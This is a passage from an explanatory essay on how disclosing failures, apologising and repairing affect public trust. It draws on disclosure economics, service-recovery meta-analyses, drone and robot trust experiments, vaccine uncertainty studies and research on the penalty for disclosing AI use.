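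Openness also does not make failures reassuring on average. In the example, 55 per cent of operators disclose and end at 0.40 per cent, while the 45 per cent that conceal end at 0.74 per cent once exposed. The average is 0.55 per cent, which is still worse than before the failure. People can think better of the operators that disclose only because they have reason to think worse of those that conceal.

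### Why disclosure has to cost dishonest operators more

The chance that the operator is honest rises from 50 to 82 per cent only because honest operators disclose failures 90 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 20 per cent. If both disclosed equally often, disclosure would leave that chance at 50 per cent and the fatal risk at 0.55. If dishonest operators disclose more than about 56 per cent of the time, disclosure no longer raises confidence above its level before the failure.

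People put the fatal risk at 0.40 per cent after a disclosure, at about 0.50 if they never learn of the failure, and at 0.74 if someone exposes it. On these figures, even dishonest operators would do better to disclose a failure than to hide it successfully. They would therefore copy the honest ones until disclosure was no longer evidence of honesty, unless disclosing had some further disadvantage for them.

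Publishing a full account of a failure is often riskier for an operator with something to hide, so doing it is some evidence of honesty. The account draws inspectors, who may find an unrepaired fault or a file of warnings that managers ignored. An operator that has made the repair has less to fear from an inspection. Any operator can issue a press release about how seriously it takes safety at almost no risk, so the release is no evidence of honesty.

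The economist Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, looked at sellers whose quality nobody can check in advance. A doctor may claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but patients cannot verify this. Such a seller can promise to pay if things go wrong, and that promise costs more to someone whose product is worse. If the air taxi's operator pledged £10 million for every future failure, the pledge would cost it, on average, about £79,000 a flight if it had made the repair and £198,000 if it had not.

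In Grossman's model, buyers refuse anything less than a full warranty, so every seller offers one. He concludes that fully covered buyers no longer need to care about quality, not that they learn which sellers are good. This reasoning applies poorly to fatal risks, because no payment compensates a passenger who has died.

A reputation for candour can build up over time. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) includes an honest type of sender who always reveals everything, and the audience discounts that sender's reports less. However, in *The Kind of Silence* (2022), which models company reporting, a firm that is always candid must release potentially bad news more often, and its value may fall further than if it had kept quiet.

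### When people read silence as bad news

Under some conditions an operator gains nothing by staying silent, even if nobody ever exposes the failure. Grossman explains why with the example of a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

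Economists call it unravelling when each operator that discloses its record gives the next-best one a reason to do the same. Suppose five operators had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures last year, and each can prove its number. If all keep quiet, the public assumes each had the average, 2, so the operator with none publishes its record. The average among the silent four is now 2.5, so the operator with 1 failure publishes too, followed by the one with 2 and then the one with 3. Only the operator with 4 is still silent, and the public can work out its number.

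Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is to assume that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

If unravelling worked perfectly, dishonest operators would disclose as fully as honest ones, out of self-interest. The public would learn all about the failure, but openness would not help them judge which operators were honest enough to trust with the repair. The 82 per cent figure in the air taxi example depends on unravelling being incomplete.

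Disclosure is usually incomplete, and Milgrom identified one reason, which is that real buyers, unlike the buyer in his model, can rarely check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested another model in which nobody can verify how much the salesman knows, but did not build it. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye took up the problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), for company managers who hold news that would move the share price without changing future earnings. His key insight, according to *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), is that managers who have information can pretend to have none, because investors cannot tell the difference.

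The apple example shows that the more likely buyers think it is that a seller knows his count, the less he can hide. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, but half of sellers have never counted their apples and cannot prove that they haven't. Buyers can no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty, so they will pay for about 41 apples. A seller who has counted 60 therefore says so, while one who has counted 20 keeps quiet and passes for someone who never counted. If only one seller in ten has not counted, buyers will pay for about 24 apples in an unlabelled box.

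The same calculation works for flights. Assume that nobody can hide a death, and that operators conceal 45 per cent of survived failures, as in the example above. When the air taxi's operator reports nothing after a flight, the chance that it is hiding a failure is only 0.23 per cent. For the rocket's operator it would be 5.3 per cent. Where failures are rare, an operator that reports nothing nearly always has nothing to report, so one that is hiding a failure attracts little suspicion. Even after a failure that everyone has seen, an operator that knows the root cause can say that its engineers are still looking, because in the first few days that will often be true of honest operators.

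Disclosure may also be expensive. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives the usual view that this cost leads those with news below some threshold to withhold it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that this does not always happen. If silence might conceal a disaster, people can think so badly of silent firms that even a firm with poor news will pay to disclose it. In a sample of managers' earnings forecasts, they also found many negative surprises, which the standard models would rule out. They explain these by supposing that the cost of disclosure varies from firm to firm and that outsiders cannot see it.

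Another obstacle is that the audience may have only a few possible responses. A passenger can only board or stay at home, whereas Milgrom's buyer can purchase a little more whenever the news is a little better. Someone willing to accept any fatal risk below 1 per cent will respond the same way to an operator at 0.2 per cent as to one at 0.8 per cent, so the safer operator gains nothing from proving its figure. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies audiences of this kind and finds that the sender may still withhold information from them.

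Grossman noted a limit to his argument that applies especially to new technologies. The argument works if buyers can ask about the few facts that matter, but a house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask. In 1908, hardly anyone outside an airship company would have known to ask about a bearing.

### What the model leaves out

The result depends largely on the starting beliefs, and their source is not part of the model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that when a record contains few or no failures, conclusions are highly sensitive to the assessor's initial assumptions. Two people could watch the same emergency landing, one starting from the air taxi's figures and the other from the rocket's, and reach opposite opinions without either making a mistake.

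In the model, the failure rate and containment are also unrelated. But an operator that skimps on maintenance probably skimps on escape equipment too, in which case a failure should lower confidence in both. Risk analysts face this problem when they use near misses to estimate the chance of major accidents, which are too rare to provide much data. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis* proposes a Bayesian method that includes the dependence between the two. Failures also differ in kind, so passengers who survive an engine failure have learned little about their chances in a fire.

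A repair also makes the earlier evidence harder to apply, because the repaired machine is not quite the one that produced it. The air taxi example simply scales down the old failure rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more careful methods, which use a vehicle's safe operation before a change as evidence of its safety afterwards, but only on the assumption that the change was an improvement. Earlier evidence is also weaker when the vehicle stays the same but its surroundings change. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in the old conditions count as only about 120 in the new ones.

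Honesty probably affects how often an operator has failures, as well as how it repairs them. If dishonest operators have more failures, a failure is itself evidence of dishonesty, and the chance that the operator is honest should drop below 50 per cent before it discloses anything. Disclosure would then have to be stronger evidence of honesty to offset that drop.

Finally, the person in the model counts failures correctly and cares only about the risk of death. Real people often misread near misses, and they may support a technology they think is dangerous, as many Americans did with the space shuttle after the loss of Columbia.

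## Does a good repair leave people more trusting than if nothing had gone wrong?

Under some numerical assumptions, a reasonable person could gain confidence from a failure that the operator handled well. Most of the research on whether people actually do comes from marketing, where failures include lost bookings and slow meals.

In 1990 Hart, Heskett and Sasser told managers that a good recovery could win more goodwill than smooth service. Two years later McCollough and Bharadwaj named this effect the service recovery paradox. The usual explanation, as de Matos, Henrique and Rossi describe it in *Service Recovery Paradox* (2007), is that a good response can exceed what customers expect after a failure. A hotel guest who finds their room double-booked, for example, may expect little help. If the manager apologises and offers a suite at no extra charge, the guest may leave happier than someone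 whose room was ready. If the manager does little, the guest has the poor response to complain about as well as the booking.

Attention may also play a part. People barely notice service that goes as expected, but they watch closely once something unexpected happens, so the way staff handle a problem strongly affects their final judgement. A good repair also shows that the firm can and will put things right, which an untroubled stay cannot show. Similarly, in the earlier model of the test rocket, a survived failure revealed more about containment than a flawless flight did.

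### Satisfied customers who may not come back

To pool the evidence, De Matos and colleagues found 333 articles and dissertations on service failure, 21 of which tested the paradox, on 24 separate samples. They left out one sample of about 48,000 people because it would have dominated the pooled result. They expressed each result as a correlation, which is positive if customers had a higher opinion after a failure and a very good recovery than after no failure.

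| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 18 | 7,502 | 0.125 | 0.017 |
| Intention to buy again | 12 | 7,788 | −0.072 | 0.068 |
| Word of mouth | 6 | 672 | −0.080 | 0.330 |
| Corporate image | 2 | 762 | −0.084 | 0.556 |

The paradox appears only for satisfaction, where the correlation of 0.125 amounts to a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen customer with a well-repaired failure would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen customer with no failure about 57 times in 100. The other three averages are slightly negative, but none is far enough from zero to rule out chance. Only one sample included a measure of trust, so no average could be calculated for it.

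Even the result for satisfaction depends heavily on hotels. The four hotel samples averaged 0.495, the five restaurant samples 0.044, and the nine samples from all other services −0.057. De Matos and colleagues suggest that travellers cannot easily switch hotels mid-trip, so they press for a solution and are more likely to get one.

Weaknesses in the studies mean that the pooled estimate could be too high or too low. Students showed a larger effect than other people (0.184 against 0.060), although that difference could be chance, and studies with more reliable questionnaires found a smaller effect. But most of the studies were small. On average they had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the pooled size, and the four with a better than even chance found an average effect of 0.334.

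A customer may be satisfied with how a firm recovers from a failure and still not return. De Matos and colleagues suggest that people rating their satisfaction think about the recovery and what they got out of it, such as a free meal, but when they decide whether to go back, they remember that the firm failed to deliver the first time. Confidence in a technology is more like the decision to go back. On that reading, the marketing evidence gives little reason to expect confidence to rise above its earlier level after a failure, even a well-handled one.

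The studies also compare ordinary service with the best-handled failures, which are rare. Most dissatisfied customers never complain, and few recoveries satisfy those who do.

### Which failures people forgive

The psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory holds that people who learn of a bad outcome look for its cause. They judge whether the cause lay inside the organisation, whether the organisation could have controlled it, and whether it is likely to last. Trust should fall most when the cause was internal, controllable and lasting.

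Role-play experiments on business students gave results in line with the theory. *The service recovery paradox* (Magnini, Ford and colleagues, 2007) found that the paradox was most likely when the customer did not consider the failure severe, had had no earlier failure with the firm, saw the cause as temporary, and thought the firm had little control over it. These conditions come from a single service setting, and de Matos and colleagues could not check them across the literature because too few studies had measured them.

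Each condition is still plausible. A guest who has waited too long at a hotel desk may respond well to an apology, but probably not if the delay meant missing a flight. A second failure suggests that the problem lies with the firm. In a study by Smith and Bolton, diners who could not get a dish were less satisfied and less inclined to return if they thought the restaurant regularly ran out of it.

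Research on robots supports the condition about earlier failures. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises restore less trust as a robot's failures accumulate. In an experiment described in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response. An operator runs the same risk if it promises "never again" before it knows the root cause.

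For a technology, the last two conditions tend to conflict. Removing the root cause makes a failure less likely to recur, which should help, but the causes an operator can remove are mostly ones it controlled in the first place. Nobody blames an airship company for a gust of wind, which it cannot prevent, but people can blame it for a badly designed mooring, which it can fix.

The historical cases only partly fit the conditions. Newspapers blamed the loss of LZ 4 on bad luck, which fits, but it was not a first failure, because a storm had already wrecked LZ 2. NASA could have prevented the error in Hubble's mirror. Its rating rebounded after the repair but did not rise above the 1991 level.

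### A near miss with a drone

The closest test on a new technology is the drone experiment by Mehta and colleagues, who drew on attribution theory to choose two causes for the failure. One was strong winds, which AeRobo, the invented drone company, could not control, and the other was its pilot entering the wrong flight details, which it could have prevented.

AeRobo either apologized and took full responsibility for the near miss, made the excuse that the event was mostly out of its control, or denied that any real crisis had occurred. The table gives the average trustworthiness scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, for all six combinations of cause and response.

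| Cause in the second story | After the near miss | After an apology | After an excuse | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong winds | 4.19 | 4.51 | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| Pilot's error | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Trustworthiness ratings fell whatever the cause of the failure. Among readers who were told about the winds, ratings fell 0.56 points from 4.75. Readers were assigned to stories at random, so the other group's ratings presumably started at about the same level and fell by about a point.

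In both halves of the experiment, only apology stopped the fall, although Mehta and colleagues had expected denial to work best when the winds were to blame. No response brought the score back to 4.75, but apology recovered more than half of the loss when the wind was the cause and only about an eighth when the pilot was.

Where the pilot was at fault, apology's small lead over denial could be due to chance. Judging by the published standard errors, its larger lead over the excuse could be too. Mehta and colleagues report that ratings kept falling in the denial group, but the group's final average of 3.79 is slightly above the 3.75 average for all these readers before the third story. Ratings could have fallen only if the denial group was already above that overall average before the third story.

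The wording of the responses may also have affected the results. AeRobo's excuse was that it could not have foreseen an altimeter failure, but readers had just learned that the cause was the wind or the pilot. Some of them may have rated the company lower for contradicting the news. Excuses have done better in other studies. *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that excuses helped more than justifications. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment in which a robot that had strayed from its instructions regained most trust by blaming outside factors. The drone experiment therefore shows only that one implausible excuse failed, not that excuses fail in general.

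### From one company to a whole industry

An operator's response could affect more than its own reputation if people judge a technology by the companies they have heard of. Mehta and colleagues found a chain of links from a company's perceived trustworthiness to trust in the company, then to trust in the industry, and then to acceptance of drones. Each coefficient in the table is the expected difference in one measure, in standard deviations, when the previous measure differs by one standard deviation. The last row is the product of the three coefficients.

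| Link | Before the near miss | After the near miss | After the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness to trust in the company | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Trust in the company to trust in the industry | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Trust in the industry to acceptance of drones | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Whole chain | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

People's opinions of AeRobo and of drones were more closely connected at the end than at the start. The bad news may have led people to treat the company as typical of its industry. Or they may simply have become more consistent because they answered the same questions three times in one sitting.

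The company's choice of response was only weakly linked to its perceived trustworthiness (a coefficient of about 0.10), which implies an indirect effect of about 0.05 on acceptance of drones. On these figures, a good apology helps the technology, but too little to show up clearly in an opinion poll.

One machine's failure can also reduce trust in others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Research summarised in *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a person's failure lowered their opinion of other people. If people see the machines in a new industry as similar, a careless operator's accident will also reduce trust in its more careful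 rivals.

Distrust may not spread in the same way when people can blame a human. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI did not change significantly. After a drone failure, people might similarly lose trust in the pilot but not in the drone.

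These results all concern the spread of distrust. The drone experiment is only indirect evidence on the separate question of whether a good repair by one operator can raise confidence in the rest of its industry.

### Mistakes and lies

AeRobo's near miss raised doubts about its competence, and failures of competence are easier to repair than failures of honesty. The main evidence comes from the two accountant experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which students also rated whether they would hire the candidate. In the first experiment, 200 students judged her without any official ruling. They were more willing to hire her if she apologised for ignorance (4.56 out of 7) than if she denied it (4.22), but when the accusation was cheating, a denial (4.45) worked better than an apology (3.57).

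This fits Kim and colleagues' view that people infer more from one dishonest act than from one poor performance. Admitting a mistake reveals little about someone's general competence, and the promise to do better is believable, but admitting to fraud confirms that the person was dishonest, which matters most when others decide whether to trust them.

Apologising for ignorance helped the candidate's integrity rating but not her competence rating, whether or not there was a ruling. An operator's apology may likewise protect its reputation for honesty without reducing doubts about the machine.

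In the second experiment, 444 students read an official ruling, and one result looks like an absolute rise. When the candidate denied cheating and the ruling cleared her, students rated their readiness to hire her at 5.67, compared with 5.28 and 4.84 in the two pilot groups, which had heard no accusation. Her competence rating was also higher than in the pilot, and her integrity rating was about the same. The comparison is rough because different students took part in the two studies. If her standing did rise, it was because she turned out to have done nothing wrong, so the result doesn't help an operator whose machine did fail.

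The same experiment shows that a lie can do little damage. When the ruling found her guilty of cheating, her integrity rating was 2.72 if she had denied it and 2.63 if she had confessed. The false denial made students much less willing to hire her (2.82, against 4.07 after a confession), but Kim and colleagues found virtually no penalty on most of their other measures.

Later work has mostly confirmed the finding about competence. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, repeated that half of the experiment with 204 Swiss employees. The candidate had sent a confidential email to a whole department. Participants gave her an average trust rating of 5.34 if she apologised and 4.58 if she denied the mistake and blamed unclear instructions. They then learned that her years of commitment had kept a local volleyball club going. This raised trust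 by a similar amount in both groups, so the candidate who had denied her mistake did not catch up. Every participant heard about a mistake, so the study shows that an apology led to more trust than a denial, but not whether it led to more trust than if there had been no mistake.

The finding about honesty is less secure when the accused is a company. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) reports an experiment in which 282 students in Sweden read that an invented energy company had bribed foreign officials. Even when the story included hidden-camera footage of an official taking a bribe, students who read a denial judged the company's integrity and benevolence more favourably than those who read an apology. The researchers had expected denial to work only if the evidence was weak. The two responses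 did about equally well on ratings of the company's ability and on students' willingness to trust it.

In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018) found the opposite in an experiment on 368 people. After an ethical failure, an apology repaired trust better than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame, because people found it more credible. They still called apology a "double-edged sword" because it also had effects that worked against the repair. Nobody has established why the two studies disagree, though their scenarios and the companies' exact wording differed.

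The disagreement may not matter much for most technical accidents. Fuoli and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on corporate crises, most of which favoured apology, mainly used accidents, which people tend to blame on incompetence. The disagreement matters more once the public suspects that an operator knew about a fault and kept quiet. In both the accountant and drone experiments, somebody else had already made the news public, so neither tests what happens when an operator discloses a failure first.

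### From hotel rooms to dangerous machines

A hotel guest who gets a free suite benefits even if the hotel's service doesn't improve. Such compensation may explain much of the paradox without any change in trust. After an emergency landing, an airline can offer passengers a refund or a free flight, but the flight is worth little to someone who now thinks the aircraft might crash. Most of the people whose confidence a poll measures were never on board and receive no compensation.

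The guest can also inspect the repair by walking into the new room, whereas a passenger has to rely on what the operator or an investigator says about a redesigned valve. Unlike good service recovery, a technical repair therefore needs someone credible to vouch for it.

Severity is harder to compare, because a failure that kills nobody might count as mild by its outcome but not by what could have happened. The drone near miss damaged nothing but still reduced trust in AeRobo considerably. Mehta and colleagues suggest that readers may not distinguish between a near miss and an accident. If people respond to what could have happened, few failures of aircraft or reactors will be mild enough to meet the conditions in which Magnini and colleagues found the paradox.

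Findings about attribution probably carry over from hotels to drones better than findings about satisfaction, because people ask who was to blame and whether it will happen again in both cases. The accountant and drone experiments involved no refunds or gifts, and in both, an apology for a failure of competence partly restored trust.

However, neither experiment tested a real repair. The accountant promised it would not happen again, and AeRobo expressed regret, but nobody showed that anything had changed. In the robot research described earlier, trust rose above its starting level only after the robot's behaviour visibly improved. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing technical responses alongside apologies. For AeRobo, that could mean a fourth news story in which the company shows that its software now rejects impossible flight details.

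## Does openness about bad news raise trust, or willingness to use the technology?

In the accountant and drone experiments, people had already heard the bad news from someone else. Other experiments vary what a speaker chooses to reveal, usually without an apology or repair. Most are about vaccines, politicians or AI-written work rather than machines, but several measure trust in the speaker separately from willingness to use the product.

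Honest news about a flawed product could easily raise trust in the company while making people less willing to use the product. For example, passengers may believe an airline more after it discloses an engine problem, but they also have a reason to avoid the aircraft.

### Vaccines with admitted drawbacks

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, found this split in preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. Participants read about a hypothetical vaccine. According to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns (2023), in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, an open message might admit that the vaccine was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine, while a vague one called it "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

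Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to have it, but it raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to have the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

The drawbacks probably reduce willingness more than the openness does. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, open messages about neutral or good features increased support for the vaccine. Someone who learns that a vaccine is less safe than a flu jab has good reason to be less keen on it.

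An authority with a mediocre vaccine can't honestly describe it as excellent, so it can only state the drawbacks or be vague about them. Compared with vague reassurance, stating the drawbacks gained trust, and Stedtnitz and colleagues note that it was barely more damaging to people's willingness to take the vaccine.

Petersen calls the hesitancy that follows an open message "reason-based". A doctor can respond to worry about a particular side effect by explaining how rare it is, but has nothing specific to address when people merely suspect that the authorities are hiding something. Petersen also expects the extra trust to help when people next decide about a vaccine, though this is a prediction, not a result of the experiments.

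### Admitting uncertainty in advance

An operator can also be open before anything goes wrong, by saying how far off its estimates might be. Stedtnitz and colleagues tested this in two stages on 2,165 people in Britain in December 2020.

Participants imagined being offered a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read the manufacturers' estimate that it was 90 per cent effective, and others read that 2 people in 10,000 would have serious side effects. Within each group, a third saw only that figure. Another third also saw a range, of 83 to 97 per cent for effectiveness or 1 to 6 in 10,000 for side effects. The rest saw the range and an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. Later in the survey, everyone in these groups read that the true figure was at the bad end of the range, either 83 per cent effectiveness or 6 people in 10,000 with serious side effects.

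The table shows how much more willing people were to have the vaccine if they had seen a range rather than a single figure. The scale runs from 0 to 6, and an asterisk marks a difference too large to attribute to chance.

| | Range only | Range and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, before the bad news | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Effectiveness, after the bad news | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Side effects, before the bad news | 0.15 | 0.11 |
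| Side effects, after the bad news | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Admitting uncertainty therefore did no harm at the start, and it helped somewhat when the vaccine proved less effective than estimated. The benefit was smaller than the gap in the "after" figures, because people who had seen only the range were already slightly ahead. Their lead grew by 0.12 points, and the lead of those who had also read the explanation grew by 0.20. For side effects, the growth was too small to distinguish from chance.

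The range seems to have worked by making the bad news less surprising. Among people who had seen only the 90 per cent figure, 80 per cent said the vaccine had turned out a little less effective than they had expected, compared with fewer than 60 per cent of those who had seen a range.

A comparison group of 538 people read nothing about effectiveness or side effects. They were between 0.5 and 0.7 points more willing to have the vaccine than people who had read about side effects in any form. Mentioning side effects at all reduced willingness by more than giving a range later protected it. Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that no democratic government could keep news of real side effects from getting out, even if this result might make silence look attractive to a manufacturer.

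That experiment measured belief in the vaccine and willingness to have it, but not whether people's trust in the manufacturers changed. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on 328 British adults that also measured trust. Half read a government representative's statement that a vaccine was 60 per cent effective. The other half read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40 per cent.

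The two announcements produced almost identical trust and willingness at first. After the contradiction, both measures fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had heard the confident version. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation for each measure (d = 0.34).

The 40 per cent figure was outside the range the representative had given, so admitting uncertainty may help even when the range turns out to be wrong. But the confident announcement also made a stronger promise, saying that the government "will be able to" lift its restrictions, while the cautious one said it "may be able to". Some of the extra loss of trust could be a reaction to that promise.

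How a speaker expresses uncertainty also matters. Research reviewed by Stedtnitz and colleagues suggests that people react worst when experts disagree, and that a numerical range harms trust less than a verbal warning. An operator would probably do better to say "between one and six failures in 10,000 flights" than "we cannot be sure how often it will fail".

### Stealing thunder

Crisis researchers use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing one's own wrongdoing or failure before anyone else can. Unlike an apology, it does not require the speaker to express regret or even explain what happened.

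Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, asked 201 Canadian students to read about Brian Wallace, a fictional politician whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 when an oversight committee revealed the donation and at 4.75 when he revealed it himself. They rated him higher still when he also explained why he was coming forward (5.63) or how his team had found the problem (5.73).

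The researchers then pooled this experiment with five others, for a total of 1,573 participants. In some of the others, Brian was a doctor whose poor aftercare had harmed a patient. The pool covers only one team's work, but it includes previously unpublished results, so it should be less biased towards successes. Speaking first improved ratings of trustworthiness (an effect of 0.13, expressed as a correlation), credibility (0.09) and expertise (0.08). For comparison, the one-point gap in the politician's trustworthiness is 0.14 on the same measure. Explaining the confession further improved ratings of trustworthiness and credibility, but not expertise.

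These experiments also help to separate the effect of openness from that of repair. Brian put things right in some versions, for example by returning the money, but not in others. Repair made no detectable difference to how trustworthy the students found him or to the benefit of speaking first. It may still matter for a machine, because the students were judging a man's character and did not have to rely on anything he had repaired.

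The evidence on faulty products is less encouraging. Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink (2018), in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*, compared a brand that had sold a harmful product with one that had behaved immorally. Disclosing the problem before others did preserved customers' trust after the immoral behaviour but gave no advantage after the harmful product. Most technical failures are closer to the harmful-product case. However, Hegner and colleagues say that earlier studies had found a benefit in product crises too. Their own study divided 180 participants among four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

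Several other conditions seem to matter:

- **Reputation.** In *Softening the blow* (2013), it made no difference to companies with a good reputation whether they or someone else broke the news. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that speaking first worked better with people who were attached to the brand. The two results don't fit together easily.
- **Motive.** Lee also found that the tactic worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. According to research cited by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, people give a confession more credit when the speaker would probably have got away with silence. This fits the earlier argument that disclosure is evidence of honesty only if it costs something.
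- **Culture.** Zhou and Shin (2017), in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises from Western and other countries and concluded that the strategy may not be equally effective everywhere.

Lee's participants judged the crisis equally severe no matter who announced it. Announcing a failure first can therefore improve people's opinion of the speaker without making the failure seem less severe.

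When a failure happens in public, the operator can break the news only of what the crowd could not see, as Count Zeppelin did when he revealed his cracked engine wheel.

### The penalty for disclosing AI use

Openness can also reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants according to the trade publication Verdict. People consistently placed less trust in professors, managers, analysts and investment funds that disclosed their use of AI than in those that said nothing. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

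This seems to contradict the research on stealing thunder because the two compared openness with different alternatives. Brian's openness was compared with exposure by a committee, whereas the AI users' openness was compared mainly with saying nothing and not being exposed. When Schilke and Reimann included exposure by a third party, it damaged trust more than disclosure did.

| Experiments | Alternative to openness | Effect of openness on trust in the speaker |
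|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues | Vague reassurance | Higher |
| Batteux and colleagues | A confident claim, later contradicted | Higher |
| Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues | Exposure by someone else | Higher |
| Schilke and Reimann | Exposure by someone else | Higher |
| Schilke and Reimann | Silence | Lower |

Someone who cares only about being trusted should therefore disclose bad news if it is likely enough to come out anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a speaker's trustworthiness at 4.5 if the speaker discloses the news, 5 if the speaker hides it successfully, and 3.5 if the speaker hides it and is found out. Compared with disclosure, silence gains half a point if the news stays hidden and loses a full point if it comes out, so disclosure is the better choice when the chance of exposure is above one in three. That chance is much higher than one in three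 for a failure in front of cameras, but it may be lower for a near miss that only the control room saw.

The amount of detail may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 40 people read news articles that an AI tool had edited or largely written. Everyone began with four articles that did not mention AI. Some people then read articles with a one-line note about the AI tool, while others read articles with a detailed note listing what the tool had done, stating that a human had reviewed the article and giving an address for reporting errors. The analysis covers the 34 people who noticed the notes, 16 in the one-line group and 18 in the detailed group.

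Trust fell only with the detailed note, and only for lifestyle articles, where it averaged 9.18 out of 15, compared with 9.94 with no note and 10.16 with one line. Trust in political articles hardly changed. Readers said they would subscribe to the outlet 50 per cent of the time with no note, 44 per cent with one line and 28 per cent with the detailed note. That last drop could just about be chance, except where the AI had written most of the text. There, only 4 of the 18 readers would subscribe.

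Even so, 22 of the 34 said they preferred the detailed note. Prajod and colleagues suggest that the detailed note may have overloaded readers with information. It also disclosed more, listing drafting and "factual synthesis" among the tool's tasks. A study with so few readers is weak evidence that operators should say less.

The penalty may not be universal. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reviews several recent studies and reports similar losses in news but mixed effects in advertising. All of that evidence comes from American, British and Dutch samples.

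### Admitting a practice and admitting a failure

People may react differently to hearing that someone used AI to write a report, which is a practice, than to hearing that an airship was lost, which is a failure.

A practice can seem illegitimate even when it causes no harm. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, argue that people take it for granted that humans do certain kinds of work, so someone who discloses using AI appears to depart from the normal way of working, to be less committed to the job and to produce something less authentic. An engine failure breaks no such norm, because everyone knows that engines sometimes fail. Glessmer (2025), in a blog post on the research, compares disclosing AI use to declaring a conflict of interest, which is also a standing fact about the speaker rather than a mishap.

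People also usually continue a practice after disclosing it. An operator that admits a failure presumably wants to prevent the next one, but a professor who admits to marking essays with AI may well mark the next batch the same way. This fits Eiser and White's finding that news about policies affects trust more than news about single events.

A third possibility is that people often already know about a failure, so admitting it mainly shows honesty, whereas admitting a hidden practice gives them something new to dislike. This can't be the whole explanation, because Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust whether or not people already knew that AI was involved.

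These explanations are conjectures until someone compares the two kinds of admission in a single experiment. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the penalty for AI use will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable.

The distinction between failures and practices matters for accident reports because a full account of a failure usually reveals practices too. In the drone example, a pilot's wrong entry is a failure, while using software that accepts any figures and never checking them are company practices. An operator that fully explains the root cause may therefore gain trust for admitting the failure but lose some for revealing how it normally works.

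### Which kind of rise?

In these experiments, people trusted an open speaker more than one who was vague, overconfident or exposed by somebody else. They did not trust an open speaker more than one who kept quiet about using AI and was never found out.

The experiments provide no evidence that trust rose above its level before the bad news. Nobody rated Brian before the donation became known, so his scores can't show whether confessing left him better off than if he had done nothing wrong. Batteux and colleagues did measure trust before and after the bad news, and it fell in both groups. The experiments don't show a rebound either, since that would require at least one more measurement after trust had fallen.

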